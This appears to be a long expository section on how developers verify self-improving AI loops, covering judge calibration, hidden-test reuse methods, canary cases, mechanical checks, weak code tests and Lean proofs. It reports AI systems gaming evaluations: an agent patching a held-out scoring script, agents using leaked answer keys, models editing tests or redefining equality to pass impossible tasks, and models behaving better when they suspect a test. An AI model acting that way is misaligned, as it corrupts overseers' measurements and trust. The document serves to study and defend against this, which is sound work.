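The ordinary judge and the answer-first judge are both language models that generate claims, and neither observes anything new. A theory that puts them in one category for that reason misses a difference that matters to developers. In Zhou's results, the answer-first judge's approval is much stronger evidence that an answer is right. One measure of this strength is the share of right answers a judge accepts divided by the share of wrong answers it accepts. The ratio is about 1.07 (96.5/90.6) for the ordinary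 judge after self-play and about 81 (97/1.2) for the judge that solved the problems blind. If 20 per cent of answers are right, approval by the ordinary judge raises the probability that an answer is right to 21 per cent, while approval by the blind solver raises it to about 95 per cent.

Romanchuk and Bondar could reply that these ratios come from comparing the verdicts with an answer key, which neither judge supplied. They would be right that a model's approval, even when it is good evidence, has to be checked against something other than another model's approval to establish how good it is. But they are wrong to rule out calibration as a remedy, because a judge with known error rates gives usable evidence even if it observes nothing itself.

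Training in a loop changes those error rates. By the same measure, approval by Zhou's ordinary judge was worth about 1.48 before self-play and 1.07 after two rounds of training. A developer who had calibrated the judge only at the start would have kept relying on an outdated figure, so developers have to repeat the calibration on the candidate's latest answers, using an answer key that the loop can't learn from.

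## Hidden tests and the effect of reusing them

An answer key can expose a grader's errors only as long as the loop has not learned from it. Developers therefore keep some tests hidden, so that neither the candidate nor the process that proposes changes can see the items or their answers. But a loop needs a verdict in every round, and each verdict reveals a little about the test.

### What has to stay hidden

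The candidate must read the questions to answer them, but it should not see the answers, and the proposer should see neither. The scoring code also needs protection. A candidate that can read the code may find shortcuts, such as a default score for unreadable answers, and one that can edit the code can give itself any score. The census by Chen and colleagues includes an agent, evolved by a research system called AIDE², that patched a held-out scoring script.

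Results for individual items reveal the most about a hidden test. If the test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and the loop learns which of its answers were right, a single submission reveals the whole key. If the loop learns only the pass rate, it can still find the key in about 1,000 submissions by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the rate rises or falls. Random guessing can recover part of the key with far fewer submissions. Someone who knows nothing about the subject could submit 100 random sets of answers, reverse every set that scores below 50 per cent, and take a majority vote on each question. The combined answers should score about 60 per cent on this test, though the same person would still score 50 per cent on any other. The vote works because it combines many sets that each match the key slightly more often than chance.

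In much the same way, a gate that keeps high-scoring changes can accumulate ones that scored well by luck, even if nobody intends an attack. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies this problem in machine-learning competitions, where participants repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard. They note that the error in an ordinary leaderboard's scores can grow with the square root of the number of submissions, so four times as many submissions can double it.

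People can also leak a hidden test. A developer who adjusts the loop after seeing a disappointing score has used the test for selection, even if no model ever saw the test items.

### Progress in a loop that improves nothing

Chen and colleagues calculate how much apparent progress selection alone can create. In their null loop, every proposal is exactly as good as the starting system, so all differences in score are noise. The gate accepts any proposal that scores higher than the current version.

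The gate accepts the first proposal if it outscores the starting system, which happens half the time. It accepts the second only if that proposal has the highest of three scores, which has a probability of one third. The expected number of accepted changes after N proposals is therefore

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1).

This comes to 2.9 for 25 proposals, 4.2 for 99 and 6.5 for 1,000.

The final version has the highest of all N + 1 scores. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the highest of 100 scores is on average 2.51σ above the true value. For a system that gets half the questions right on a 625-question test, σ is 2 points, so 99 useless proposals would produce a reported gain of about 5 points. An audit on fresh tasks with an unbiased grader would show no gain on average.

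The calculation assumes that the noise in each score is independent. In real loops, every candidate usually answers the same questions, so some of the luck is common to all of them and cancels out. If the noise in any two scores has a correlation of ρ, the false gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 would cut the 5 points to 2.5. The expected number of accepted changes would still be 4.2 (or zero if the correlation were perfect), so a long list of accepted changes is poor evidence of progress.

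The effect shows up in real systems. The developers of Athanor, a system for automated research on model training, re-evaluated 23 of its best candidates. Chen and colleagues report that the first score was higher than the average of the later ones for 19 of the 23, whereas chance alone would have produced this result for about half of them. A developer can measure the effect by running the same loop with shuffled feedback or with proposals that cannot help. Only 17 of the 90 self-described recursive systems in the census had such a control.

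### A frozen split and a sealed test

The simplest defence is to divide the cases into training and held-out sets once, before the loop starts, and never move any between them. Wahi's later system runs the whole suite once and then splits it so that both sets have the same proportion of passes and failures. The models that diagnose failures and write changes see only the training cases. The program that runs the loop uses only the overall pass rate from the held-out cases, as a warning. If the training pass rate rises and the held-out rate does not, the loop may be overfitting.

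Wahi's largest suite had 81 training cases and 19 held-out ones. One optimisation run raised the training pass rate by 11.1 points and the held-out rate by 10.5, which Wahi thinks is unlikely to be a coincidence. But 10.5 points on 19 cases is only two cases, and rerunning an unchanged suite could change the result by one case. The other holdouts had four to eight cases, so each case accounted for 12 to 25 points. Wahi used no holdout for suites of fewer than 20 cases.

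Once developers start discarding versions because of a warning from the held-out cases, those cases become part of the selection. A sealed final test avoids this because the developer runs it only once, on a version already chosen as final, and reports the result. Choosing the best of several checkpoints (versions saved during the run) by their sealed scores would again let luck influence the result.

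A sealed test measures the run as a whole, so it does not show which accepted changes helped, and its result comes too late to stop a harmful one. If the developer uses the result to plan the next run, that run needs a new test.

### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Other methods let a loop consult the same hidden test many times by restricting what it gets back. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed why an unrestricted holdout fails. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could be expected to exceed 50 per cent accuracy on new data. A simulated analyst picked 500 attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets and combined them into a classifier. It scored over 63 per cent on the holdout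 as well as on the training data, because the analyst had used the holdout to choose the attributes.

Their remedy, Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the holdout. When the analyst asks how accurate a classifier is, the program compares its accuracy on the training set and the holdout. If the figures differ by less than a threshold (about 4 points in the experiment), the program returns the training accuracy, so the analyst learns only that the two roughly agree. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout accuracy with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. The threshold is also slightly random, which makes it harder to work out the exact holdout accuracy from repeated questions.

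With Thresholdout, the analyst no longer overfitted to the holdout. In a second experiment, where 20 of the attributes were informative, the analyst still found a good classifier. In theory, the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, provided that few of them use up the budget. However, the experiment used a smaller threshold and less noise than the proof requires, so the theoretical guarantee does not cover its success.

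Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, is simpler. It releases a new score only if a submission beats the best released score by a set margin, and it rounds the new score to a multiple of that margin. If the best score so far is 70 per cent and the margin is one point, a submission that scores 70.6 gets back 70, and one that scores 71.4 gets back 71. With that margin, the released score can rise at most about 100 times, however many submissions arrive. From every other response, the submitter learns only that the submission did not clear the margin. The worst-case error grows slowly with the number of submissions k, roughly as (log k / n)^(1/3) for a test of n items.

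Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, added randomness and reduced the error from order n^(−1/3) to n^(−0.4), where n is the number of test items. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this reduces the error on a test of 10,000 items from 4.6 to 2.5 percentage points.

The Ladder was designed to keep the top score accurate, but a loop may need more than that. Suppose ten independent changes would each add half a point, too little for the Ladder to release a new score. A gate that kept only changes with a newly released score would reject all ten, although together they would add five points.

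### REUSE and the count of possible histories

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents REUSE, a gate designed specifically for self-improvement loops. The proposer never receives a score from the hidden test and learns only which candidate the gate promoted, if any.

This makes it possible to count everything the proposer could have learned. Once the starting system, the development data and the proposer's random choices are fixed, each possible sequence of promotions and rejections determines the next candidates, so someone could in principle have written them all down before opening the hidden test. For any one sequence, the test therefore works as well as an unused one. But there are many possible sequences, so REUSE requires stronger evidence as their number grows.

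For each comparison, REUSE counts the tasks on which only one of the two systems succeeds. If the candidate is no better than the current system, it should win at most half of these on average, so a large majority of wins is evidence of improvement. The probability of error that REUSE allows for a comparison in round t, after p promotions and with K candidates per round, is

δ = α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p+1)].

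Here α is the acceptable probability of at least one false promotion in the entire run, and C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to place p promotions among the earlier rounds. The factors of K account for which candidate won each time and the choice within the current round. The allowances for all possible comparisons sum to at most α.

The allowances shrink quickly. With α at 0.05 and eight candidates per round, the allowance is about 0.0016 in the first round and about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ in round 100 after three promotions. On a test of 10,000 tasks where two systems get different results on a tenth of the tasks, the smallest improvement that REUSE can reliably detect rises from about 1.2 to 2.7 points over the same rounds.

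REUSE works much less well with small tests. Suppose a candidate wins ten tasks out of 100 and loses none. A candidate that was no better would do this with a probability of about 0.00098, or once in 1,024 tries. If half the allowance goes to this test and half to estimating the size of the gain, the first-round limit is 0.00078, so REUSE would reject the candidate. REUSE is therefore better suited to data with thousands of cheap test cases than to agent benchmarks with a hundred expensive ones.

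Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a standard dataset for predicting forest cover. In each of 200 rounds, a small Qwen model proposed up to eight changes to a classification program. The hidden test had 2,000 or 10,000 examples. To check whether each accepted change had really helped, the researchers used another 50,000 examples that were not available to any gate. The table gives false promotions summed over 30 runs and the average true gain in percentage points.

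| Gate | False promotions, 2,000 examples | True gain | False promotions, 10,000 examples | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score wins | 75 | 7.04 | 71 | 7.19 |
| Population-based search ("Elite") | 89 | 6.72 | 59 | 6.85 |
| Ordinary significance test each time | 4 | 6.45 | 3 | 7.23 |
| Error allowance divided equally | 0 | 2.35 | 0 | 6.90 |
| REUSE | 0 | 7.02 | 0 | 7.19 |

The 89 false promotions were 20.7 per cent of all promotions in that condition, the highest share for any gate. REUSE reduced this to zero, but the gate that simply chose the highest score ended up with almost the same true gain. Its false promotions did little lasting harm here, although in a larger system they might add cost and make the code harder to understand.

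Dividing the error allowance equally over all 1,600 possible comparisons also prevented false promotions, even though that method ignores how later candidates depend on earlier decisions. The experiment therefore does not show that counting histories is what prevented them. REUSE did achieve more true gain than equal division, mainly on the smaller test, perhaps because it puts more of its allowance into the early rounds. Sun and colleagues have not yet tried REUSE on coding agents or on training language models.

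### How much harm reuse does in practice

Reusing a test has usually done less damage than the worst-case theory allows. Blum and Hardt applied their Ladder leaderboard to the submissions from a competition on the site Kaggle and found that little overfitting had occurred. The differences between their leaderboard and Kaggle's were not statistically significant. Sun and colleagues cite studies by Recht, Roelofs and Bertran that also found less overfitting than the theory predicts. Chen and colleagues note that Recht's study concerned ImageNet, a widely used image benchmark, and Roelofs's concerned Kaggle.

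Sun's experiment had a similar result. After up to 1,600 candidates, the gate that took the highest score overstated its final gain by only 0.43 points on the 2,000-example test and 0.15 points on the larger one. A classifier with 85 per cent accuracy has a standard error of about 0.8 points on 2,000 examples, so choosing the best of 1,600 equally good classifiers with independent noise would overstate the result by about 2.7 points. The actual overstatement was probably smaller because the candidates made many of the same predictions and there were real improvements to find.

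A-Evolve-Training used a public leaderboard for feedback while training a language model. According to Chen and colleagues, its development score reached record highs without any improvement on the external target. Reuse seems a minor problem when a test has thousands of items and real gains are easy to find. It is more concerning in loops like Wahi's, where a suite may have fewer than 20 cases and one or two lucky passes can decide what the gate keeps.

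### Cases that no honest candidate can pass

None of these statistical methods detects a candidate that has found the answers. Wahi accidentally discovered a way to detect such candidates. In a suite of 47 contract cases, one reference answer wrongly required the candidate to report a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. No sensible reading of the contract would produce that answer, but the agents that had found the cached answer keys gave it and scored 100 per cent.

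Wahi now adds such cases deliberately and calls them canaries, after the fake credentials that security teams leave for intruders to find. A perfect score triggers a search for a leak before anyone trusts the result. The method works even when nobody knows how the answers leaked, and it requires one extra case per suite.

A canary has to be practically impossible to guess, since an honest candidate would pass a yes-or-no canary half the time. It also has to be left out of the feedback to the proposer, which might otherwise try to "fix" the failure by adding a rule about full stops. A single canary can miss a partial leak. If a candidate finds the answers to a random half of the cases, the chance that these include the canary is 50 per cent. With four canaries, the chance that they include at least one is 94 per cent. To catch such a leak, the developer has to check each canary rather than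 wait for a perfect total score. Wahi acknowledges that a candidate could fail a canary on purpose, but has not seen this happen.

### How often studies use untouched tests

To find out how developers test their loops, Chen and colleagues searched a preprint archive for papers posted up to 17 October 2026 with "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant in the title or abstract. They found 173 papers, including 114 in which researchers ran a loop, evaluated it and claimed an improvement. In 90 of those 114, the researchers described their own system as recursively self-improving.

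Of the 90, 54 (60 per cent) tested the result on tasks they had not used for selection. Another 14 used their evaluation tasks for selection too, 5 held out only part of what they reported, 8 did not explain the separation between selection and evaluation tasks, and 9 reported no evaluation beyond the development tasks.

Repeated runs were much rarer. Only 20 studies (22 per cent) ran the whole loop at least twice and audited the results, while 66 reported a single run or did not give the number. Even a perfectly sealed test of one final system shows only that this system improved, not that the loop would produce an improvement again. The developers of MedForge-RSI, a loop for detecting faked medical images, found that their best result from a single run often failed to recur when they changed the random seed.

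These percentages depend on somewhat unreliable coding. An AI assistant read each paper and proposed the codes, citing supporting passages. A person then coded a random sample of 30 papers without seeing the assistant's answers. For audited reruns, the two agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. For tasks not used in selection, kappa was only 0.36. Chen and colleagues used the disagreements to clarify their rules and recoded the affected items in every study. A third reader, who didn't know which codes came from the assistant, then settled the 177 disagreements between the two original codings and sided with the person 174 times.

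Even after the recoding, Chen and colleagues think the 60 per cent is probably too high. In the human-checked sample, the figure was 45 per cent, and only 14 per cent audited repeated runs. That sample contained 22 self-described recursive systems, so the 45 per cent could plausibly be from 27 to 65 per cent. The shortage of repeated runs is a more reliable finding because the two codings largely agreed on it.

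### Related judges and recognised tests

Hiding a test keeps the loop from selecting candidates by their scores on it, but if the judge scoring the test is related to the loop's own grader, the results still reflect some of the bias the two share. In a system called MASS, one model acted as agent, evaluator and optimiser. Chen and colleagues report that the system's scores from outside judges rose, while its scores on two benchmarks with executable tests fell from 37.5 to 35.2 and from 62.6 to 61.1. One of the outside judges had also generated the synthetic tasks used in the loop.

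The Red Queen Gödel Machine, whose evaluators evolve along with its agents, had a similar problem. Its evolved proof-writing agent beat a human-engineered one when the judging panel included the system's own grader, but without that grader it scored 4.03 to the human-engineered agent's 4.08. Reporting scores with and without the loop's own grader is an easy way to show how much a result depends on it.

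A candidate model may also recognise that it is being tested, even if it has never seen any of the items. This matters only if it can tell tests from ordinary work, since a model that suspects a test equally in both would presumably behave the same way in both.

Whether a model recognises a test matters more for tests of behaviour than for tests of ability. Knowing that a mathematics problem comes from an exam does not help a model solve it, although the model could still deliberately do badly. But a model may refrain from cheating only when it suspects a test. If a loop repeatedly keeps the version that behaves best in such tests, it can favour versions that are better at spotting them. Keeping the test items secret offers little protection against this, because the model only has to recognise the kind of situation.

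## Deterministic checks as anchors

Keeping a test secret does not correct the errors of the judge that scores it. A deterministic anchor replaces the learned judge with a fixed mechanical check that runs a program, compares two values or applies rules of proof. The check returns the same verdict on the same input, however convincing that input looks.

A mechanical check keeps errors that a model shares with its judge out of the verdict, but those errors can still get in when someone writes the check. Suppose a model writes a function to find the median of a list but forgets to sort the list first. A related judge may overlook the same step when it reads the code, especially if the code includes a comment that the list is already sorted. A test that runs the function on 3, 1, 2 and checks for the correct median, 2, will fail it regardless of the comment, because the function returns 1. But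 on 1, 2, 3 the faulty function returns 2 and passes, and a model that forgot about sorting may well choose an ordered list when it writes the test.

### What a pass establishes

| Check | What a pass establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Format or contract check | The output has the required shape | Everything the output claims |
| Unit tests | The program gives the expected results on the tested inputs | Other inputs, and the expected results |
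| Exact answer | The final result matches the key | The reasoning, and the key |
| Simulator | The action works in the simulated world | Any difference between that world and the real one |
| Formal proof checker | The statement follows from the definitions and axioms | Whether it is the statement people meant |

A format check would have stopped Wahi's empty prompt, because the output contained no ratings, but it would pass random ratings. Comparison with an exact answer checks the whole result of one question, but not how the candidate reached it. Chen and colleagues' survey of 1,250 papers notes that training loops which keep every solution with a correct final answer also keep lucky guesses with wrong reasoning. A simulator can score a long series of actions, but Wang's robot passed a mechanical reach check that used the wrong shape for its arm.

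Proof checkers certify the most, because a proof that a sorting program is correct covers every possible list, while a test suite covers only the lists in it. The survey describes proof checkers as sound by construction, so that a loop could run indefinitely without accepting a false result. This holds only if the checking software is also sound, and it may not be. Gemini agents, for example, found a flaw in their proof-checking program.

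### Wahi's order of gates

Wahi's later system, PROCTOR, combines mechanical checks with a model judge. Only a coordinating agent has tools, so only it can run evaluations and change the prompt. One model, the Critic, diagnoses why cases failed but isn't allowed to suggest new wording. A second, the Optimizer, drafts a change from that diagnosis but can't test or apply it. A third, the Teacher, reviews the draft. Wahi separated diagnosis from drafting because a model that does both can invent a diagnosis to justify an edit it has already chosen.

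Let S be the current prompt and p a proposed change. M(p) is 1 if the change passes every mechanical check, and T(p) is 1 if the Teacher approves it. The system applies the change only if

M(p) = 1 and T(p) = 1,

and keeps it only if the pass rate on the training cases, R, does not fall:

R(S with p) ≥ R(S).

The mechanical checks run first. They reject a change that adds more than one example, edits more than two instructions (five in an approved restructuring), tells the candidate to read files or run commands, or alters the required output format. The Teacher then assesses what code can't check, such as whether a new rule would work on unfamiliar cases. A mechanical rejection stands even if the Teacher would have approved the change.

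Because a change needs both approvals, a lenient Teacher can't let through anything that the mechanical checks would stop. A Teacher that approved everything would be useless, but one that wrongly rejected good changes would do more harm, since nothing can overrule it. The last rule also accepts ties, so a change that affects no verdict on the 17-case suite stays in the prompt.

Running the mechanical checks first also saves money. In one run on 100 cases, the three models used about 15,000 tokens in total and the evaluation used about 45 million, while the mechanical checks cost almost nothing.

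Over about fifty iterations on ten suites, Wahi recorded 13 rejections and reversions:

| Reason | Number |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the change | 6 |
| The change told the candidate to use files or commands | 3 |
| The change added too many examples | 2 |
| A placeholder replaced the rubric | 1 |
| The candidate passed an impossible case | 1 |

This count makes the mechanical checks look more useful than they were. Both rejections for too many examples happened because the Optimizer's instructions allowed three examples and the check allowed one. The placeholder was the empty prompt, which the prototype's gate had promoted and a person had caught. The six reversions are better evidence. They show that the Teacher could tell little about a change's effect by reading it. In each, the change passed the mechanical checks and the Teacher approved it, but performance then dropped, once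 from 88.9 to 33.3 per cent.

Measurement therefore stopped the worst changes, but Wahi's measurement is only partly mechanical. In the two contract suites, a model judge decides whether each free-form answer satisfies a written assertion. The pass rate in those suites is a count of the model's judgments, and comparing two such counts with an exact rule does not make them more reliable.

### Six rounds of judge calibration

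Wahi also tried to improve the judge that rates codebases by changing its prompt between rounds and comparing its ratings of 54 codebases with the reference ratings.

| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact agreement | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of each score | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score limits for memory leaks in server code | 46.3% | 0.69 |
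| 4 | Instructions to verify step by step | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for a similar leak in interface code | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 51.9% | 0.57 |

Four rounds of rewriting the rubric achieved nothing. The sixth round kept the rubric's wording and only reversed the output order, so that the judge had to write its reasons before its score. A language model writes one token at a time, so reasons written after a score can only justify the score already given. According to Wahi, reordering worked where rewriting failed because a judge can ignore an instruction but can't base a score on reasons it hasn't written yet. Zhou's answer-first judge also improved more from a forced order than from an instruction.

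The gain is small in absolute terms. Exact agreement rose from 23 codebases to 25 in the first round and eventually to 28. Even if five codebases gained a match and none lost one, chance alone would move all five in the same direction one time in 16. Each round was also run only once, and another model supplied most of the reference ratings. The fall in average error is somewhat stronger evidence because it takes into account the size of every disagreement.

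The same prompt had agreed with the reference on 80 per cent of the 15 codebases used to tune it. That implies agreement on only about 41 per cent of the other 39, although the model-made ratings there may partly explain the drop. Judges, like candidates, can evidently overfit, in their case to the examples used to calibrate them.

### Tests that wrong programs pass

Coding agents can be graded mechanically because software projects come with tests. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, contains 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. An agent writes a patch for each issue, and the patch is graded by running the project's own tests. But the developers wrote those tests to confirm their own fixes and had no reason to anticipate every wrong fix someone else might submit.

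In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how many wrong patches pass existing tests. They had a model write tests for relevant lines of code that the existing tests never ran. They then had a model write faulty patches that still passed, and added tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, or 19.8 per cent. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 per cent, which dropped it to fifth place.

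In one issue, a program had to pass a database password to another program as text. The original test used only the password "secret", which is already text. Twenty-five patches passed without converting the password to text, although they would fail on a password stored as a number.

Some of the rejected patches may be correct. Three language models voted on whether an altered patch was equivalent to the official one, and a test written with the official patch in view can reject a different but valid solution. Yu and colleagues tried to remove such tests. The figures also do not describe today's agents, since the leading ones in the study date from 2025. The change in ranking matters most for a self-improvement loop, because a gate that used the original tests to choose between the top agents would have kept one that four others beat under stricter tests.

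Running every line of a patch would not solve the problem, because the fault may be in code the patch should have changed but did not. In one example from *Probe to Generate* (2026), a patch corrected how a web framework escapes special characters but left out a necessary change to the code that later processes links, and the tests checked only the escaped text. Sometimes nobody has written down the requirement. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found issue descriptions that were too vague to determine the right behaviour, and traced 36.4 per cent of the clearly wrong patches to faulty changes beyond those in the official fix.

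These agents were not necessarily trying to exploit the weak tests they passed, but others deliberately cheat. ImpossibleBench, a benchmark described in *Truthgate* (2026), alters coding tasks so that no honest solution can pass. Frontier models often pass anyway by editing the tests, writing special cases for the tested inputs or redefining what "equals" means. The last method works because some languages let a program return an object with its own comparison rule. A test that checks whether the result equals 7 then runs the candidate's rule, which can be written to always return true.

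A developer can prevent much of this by running the tests outside the candidate's reach and comparing plain values instead of objects. To catch answers stored for specific test inputs, the audit method in *TestJack* (2026) changes those inputs slightly. If a test uses a 2.0-kilogram parcel, a program that computes the shipping price should also handle 2.1 kilograms, while one with a stored answer will not.

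### Tests by the author of the code

In many loops the model that writes the code also writes the tests, which brings back the shared error that execution was supposed to remove. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had five models write ten solutions to each of a large set of programming tasks. They kept only faulty solutions that passed at least half of the benchmark's tests, and from these chose the hardest fault for each task. Tests that the models wrote before any code caught about 25 per cent of the faults, while tests written after the faulty code caught about 14 per cent. Asking the models to reason step by step made no difference.

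So a model that sees faulty code tends to treat the code's behaviour as intended. But three quarters of the faults also escaped the tests written first, and copying the code's behaviour can't explain those misses. The selection of hard faults explains some of them, and wrong expectations probably explain others, since *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) gave models inputs that triggered the faults and an explicit description of the right behaviour, and the models' tests still caught at most about 30 per cent.

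Ma (2026) provides some evidence to the contrary in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*. Ma asked five models for the expected results in ten real bugs and found that their answers followed the stated requirement more closely than the existing code. The sample is small, though, and Ma wrote each requirement by hand from the eventual fix, so it described precisely the behaviour that mattered, which ordinary requirements rarely do.

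The usual ways of scoring tests make the problem worse. A loop may reward a test for passing and for coverage, the share of the code that the test runs. As *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) points out, a test with a wrong expectation passes on the faulty code and covers it, so it earns the full reward. A better measure is how many deliberately broken programs the test rejects, provided that someone other than the code's author decides what counts as broken.

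### What Lean settled about the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Formal proofs avoid the sampling problem of tests. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a person or model writes a statement and its proof, and a program checks every step against fixed rules of logic. In October 2026, models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which hundreds of computer science results relied on.

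The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a certain kind of logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula holds. Trying every setting of n variables takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis was that some constant c > 0 exists for which no algorithm can solve 3-SAT in 2^(cn) steps. As Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, set out, the new algorithms need only

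2^O(n log log n / √(log n))

steps. For any c, this exponent is eventually smaller than cn.

OpenAI's model found its proof against the Exponential Time Hypothesis on 16 October and Lean verified it the next day, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. The check establishes that the formal theorem follows from its definitions, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote the proof. People still have to read the theorem and its definitions.

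A small slip in the formal statement can make a theorem worthless. Suppose it said that for every n there is a fast program for formulas with n variables. This is trivially true, because there are finitely many such formulas for each n and the program could store all the answers. The intended theorem requires a single program that works for every n. Lean would accept a correct proof of either, and the trivial one would be much easier to prove for a model rewarded for checked proofs.

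The hypothesis has two versions. *Running-Time Lower Bounds* (2026) explains that the original can be refuted with a different algorithm for each c, while refuting the "uniform" version requires a single algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n. The October algorithms refute both. A reader must also check that the formal result matches the published one. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the Lean version proves a slightly weaker time bound than OpenAI's paper. The Lean version still refutes the hypothesis, but the paper's exact bound depends on the written proof.

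How much people have to read depends on the theorem. When Anthropic had Claude agents produce a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, people wrote only the one-line statement of the goal. The agents wrote the intermediate statements and checked one another's. A shared misunderstanding of those statements could have wasted the agents' time but not made the final result false, because Lean checks that everything fits together. Fermat's theorem mentions only whole numbers and powers, so its one-line statement is easy to check. A theorem about running time also needs formal definitions of a computer and a step, which leaves more room for mistakes.

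The proof also does not show whether the result is useful. Majdoddin (2026) estimates in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* that even an improved version of Anthropic's algorithm would beat the best existing ones only on formulas with more than about 2^8,600,000,000 variables. No algorithm built in the same general way could do so below about 2^6000 variables, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Brunner and colleagues show that many of the results that relied on the refuted hypothesis still hold, in slightly weaker form, under an older assumption from 1990 that the new algorithms do not contradict.

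The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* reports that computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo told AFP that AI may now do most of the solving and leave people to verify and explain. In a self-improvement loop, the goal statement is the most important thing for people to control. If the loop only writes proofs, a sound checker will reject the invalid ones, but if it also writes its own theorems, it can fill its record with true statements that nobody wanted.

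### Work without an exact answer

Most work has neither a test suite nor a formal statement, though parts of it may allow a mechanical check. In Wahi's compliance suites, an exact comparison checks the answer's verdict on whether a clause breaks the rules, an overlap calculation scores the words it quotes as being at fault, and a model judge assesses its reasons. The preamble of favoured terms that inflated Wahi's results raised only the score for reasons.

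The overlap calculation failed differently, by rejecting correct answers that were much shorter than the reference. It divides the number of words that the answer and the reference share by the number that appear in either, and requires a result of at least 0.5. If the reference is 40 words long and the candidate quotes only the 15 that matter, the overlap is 15/40, or 0.375, and the answer fails. Persuasive wording could not fool this check, but a loop that optimises against it would train the model to quote too much.

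Another approach splits an overall judgement into yes-or-no questions, as does BinEval, a system described in the survey by Chen and colleagues. This makes a verdict easier to audit. But the list of questions can omit what matters, as the medical rubrics in Mahmoud's experiment did, and if a model answers the questions, its blind spots remain. The approach is more useful when code can answer some of the questions, such as whether a cited document contains a quoted sentence or whether the figures in a table add up.

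An expert gave a program 1 out of 5 for robustness because it leaked memory until it crashed, but Wahi's judge gave it 4. The third and fifth rounds of calibration showed that telling the judge to limit the score in such cases did not help. Wahi now proposes, but has not tested, a rule the judge could not override, which would cap the score at 2 if a check confirmed a serious leak. A program that monitors memory could check for leaks, and the judge would no longer decide how much they matter.

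Mechanical checks cannot make some distinctions. For example, a new rule that contracts may not run for more than 24 months could come from a professional standard, or from noticing that three failed cases happened to run longer. A rule based on the standard will hold for future contracts, but one based on the three cases may not. Because the two rules can have the same wording and differ only in origin, Wahi leaves it to the Teacher to tell them apart.

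A small amount of checking may have a large effect. In Mirror Loop, a study the survey describes, models from three providers revised their own work for ten rounds without outside feedback, and the amount they changed fell by 55 per cent. A single verification step in the third round increased it again. However, the study measured how much the text changed, which does not necessarily mean it improved.

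Research tasks can only partly be decomposed this way. Code can check that an experiment ran and what it produced, but assessing whether the plan was sound takes judgement. SoundnessBench, also in the survey, tests that judgement on 1,099 research proposals with soundness ratings from human reviewers, and all twelve frontier models tested tended to be too optimistic. It is even harder to judge whether a question is still worth asking. A loop with a reliable grader can keep improving its answers to a question that no longer matters, and its checks would miss this because none of them evaluates the question itself.

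## Outcomes that arrive later from outside the loop

A mechanical check tests only what somebody thought of in advance. Real use can reveal faults that nobody anticipated, including errors that every model in the loop shares, because its results don't depend on the models' judgments. Suppose all the available models misidentify a certain command as one that deletes only temporary files. The candidate puts the command in a script, and both the grader and a judge from another company approve it. Then a user runs the script and loses a folder of documents, which exposes the error.

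Replications and forecasts can expose errors that candidate models share with their graders, because a second laboratory's result depends on the experiment and a forecast event happens or doesn't, regardless of what the models predicted. If the errors in such an outcome are unrelated to the loop grader's bias, the outcome can also serve as the third measurement needed to find λ, the share of that bias that an audit inherits.

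People's verdicts are less independent of the models' errors than later outcomes are. A user who gets a confident wrong answer about a drug may thank the model for it, and an expert may have learned the same misconception as the model from the same textbooks. Verdicts help most when the people giving them have information the models lack, such as what the user wanted or how an experiment turned out.

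### What users' corrections add

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested whether users' corrections help a model fix its answers, and whether a model judge detects the improvement. They had Gemini 3 Flash plant errors in answers to 500 hard questions, such as reversing a condition or leaving out an essential detail. One damaged answer told the user to delete every account in a database instead of only the inactive ones. Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the feedback a user might give. Then Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B each revised every answer, once with the feedback and once without. A second experiment used 1,000 pieces of feedback from real chats.

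The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, first saw the feedback and checked whether each revision had fixed the error. It then compared the two revisions without seeing the feedback and chose the better one or declared a tie. The last column of the table covers only cases where the revision made with feedback fixed the error and the other did not.

| Reviser and source of errors | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge chose the fixed answer |
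|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, planted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, planted errors | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real chats | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B, real chats | 26% | 53% | 54% |

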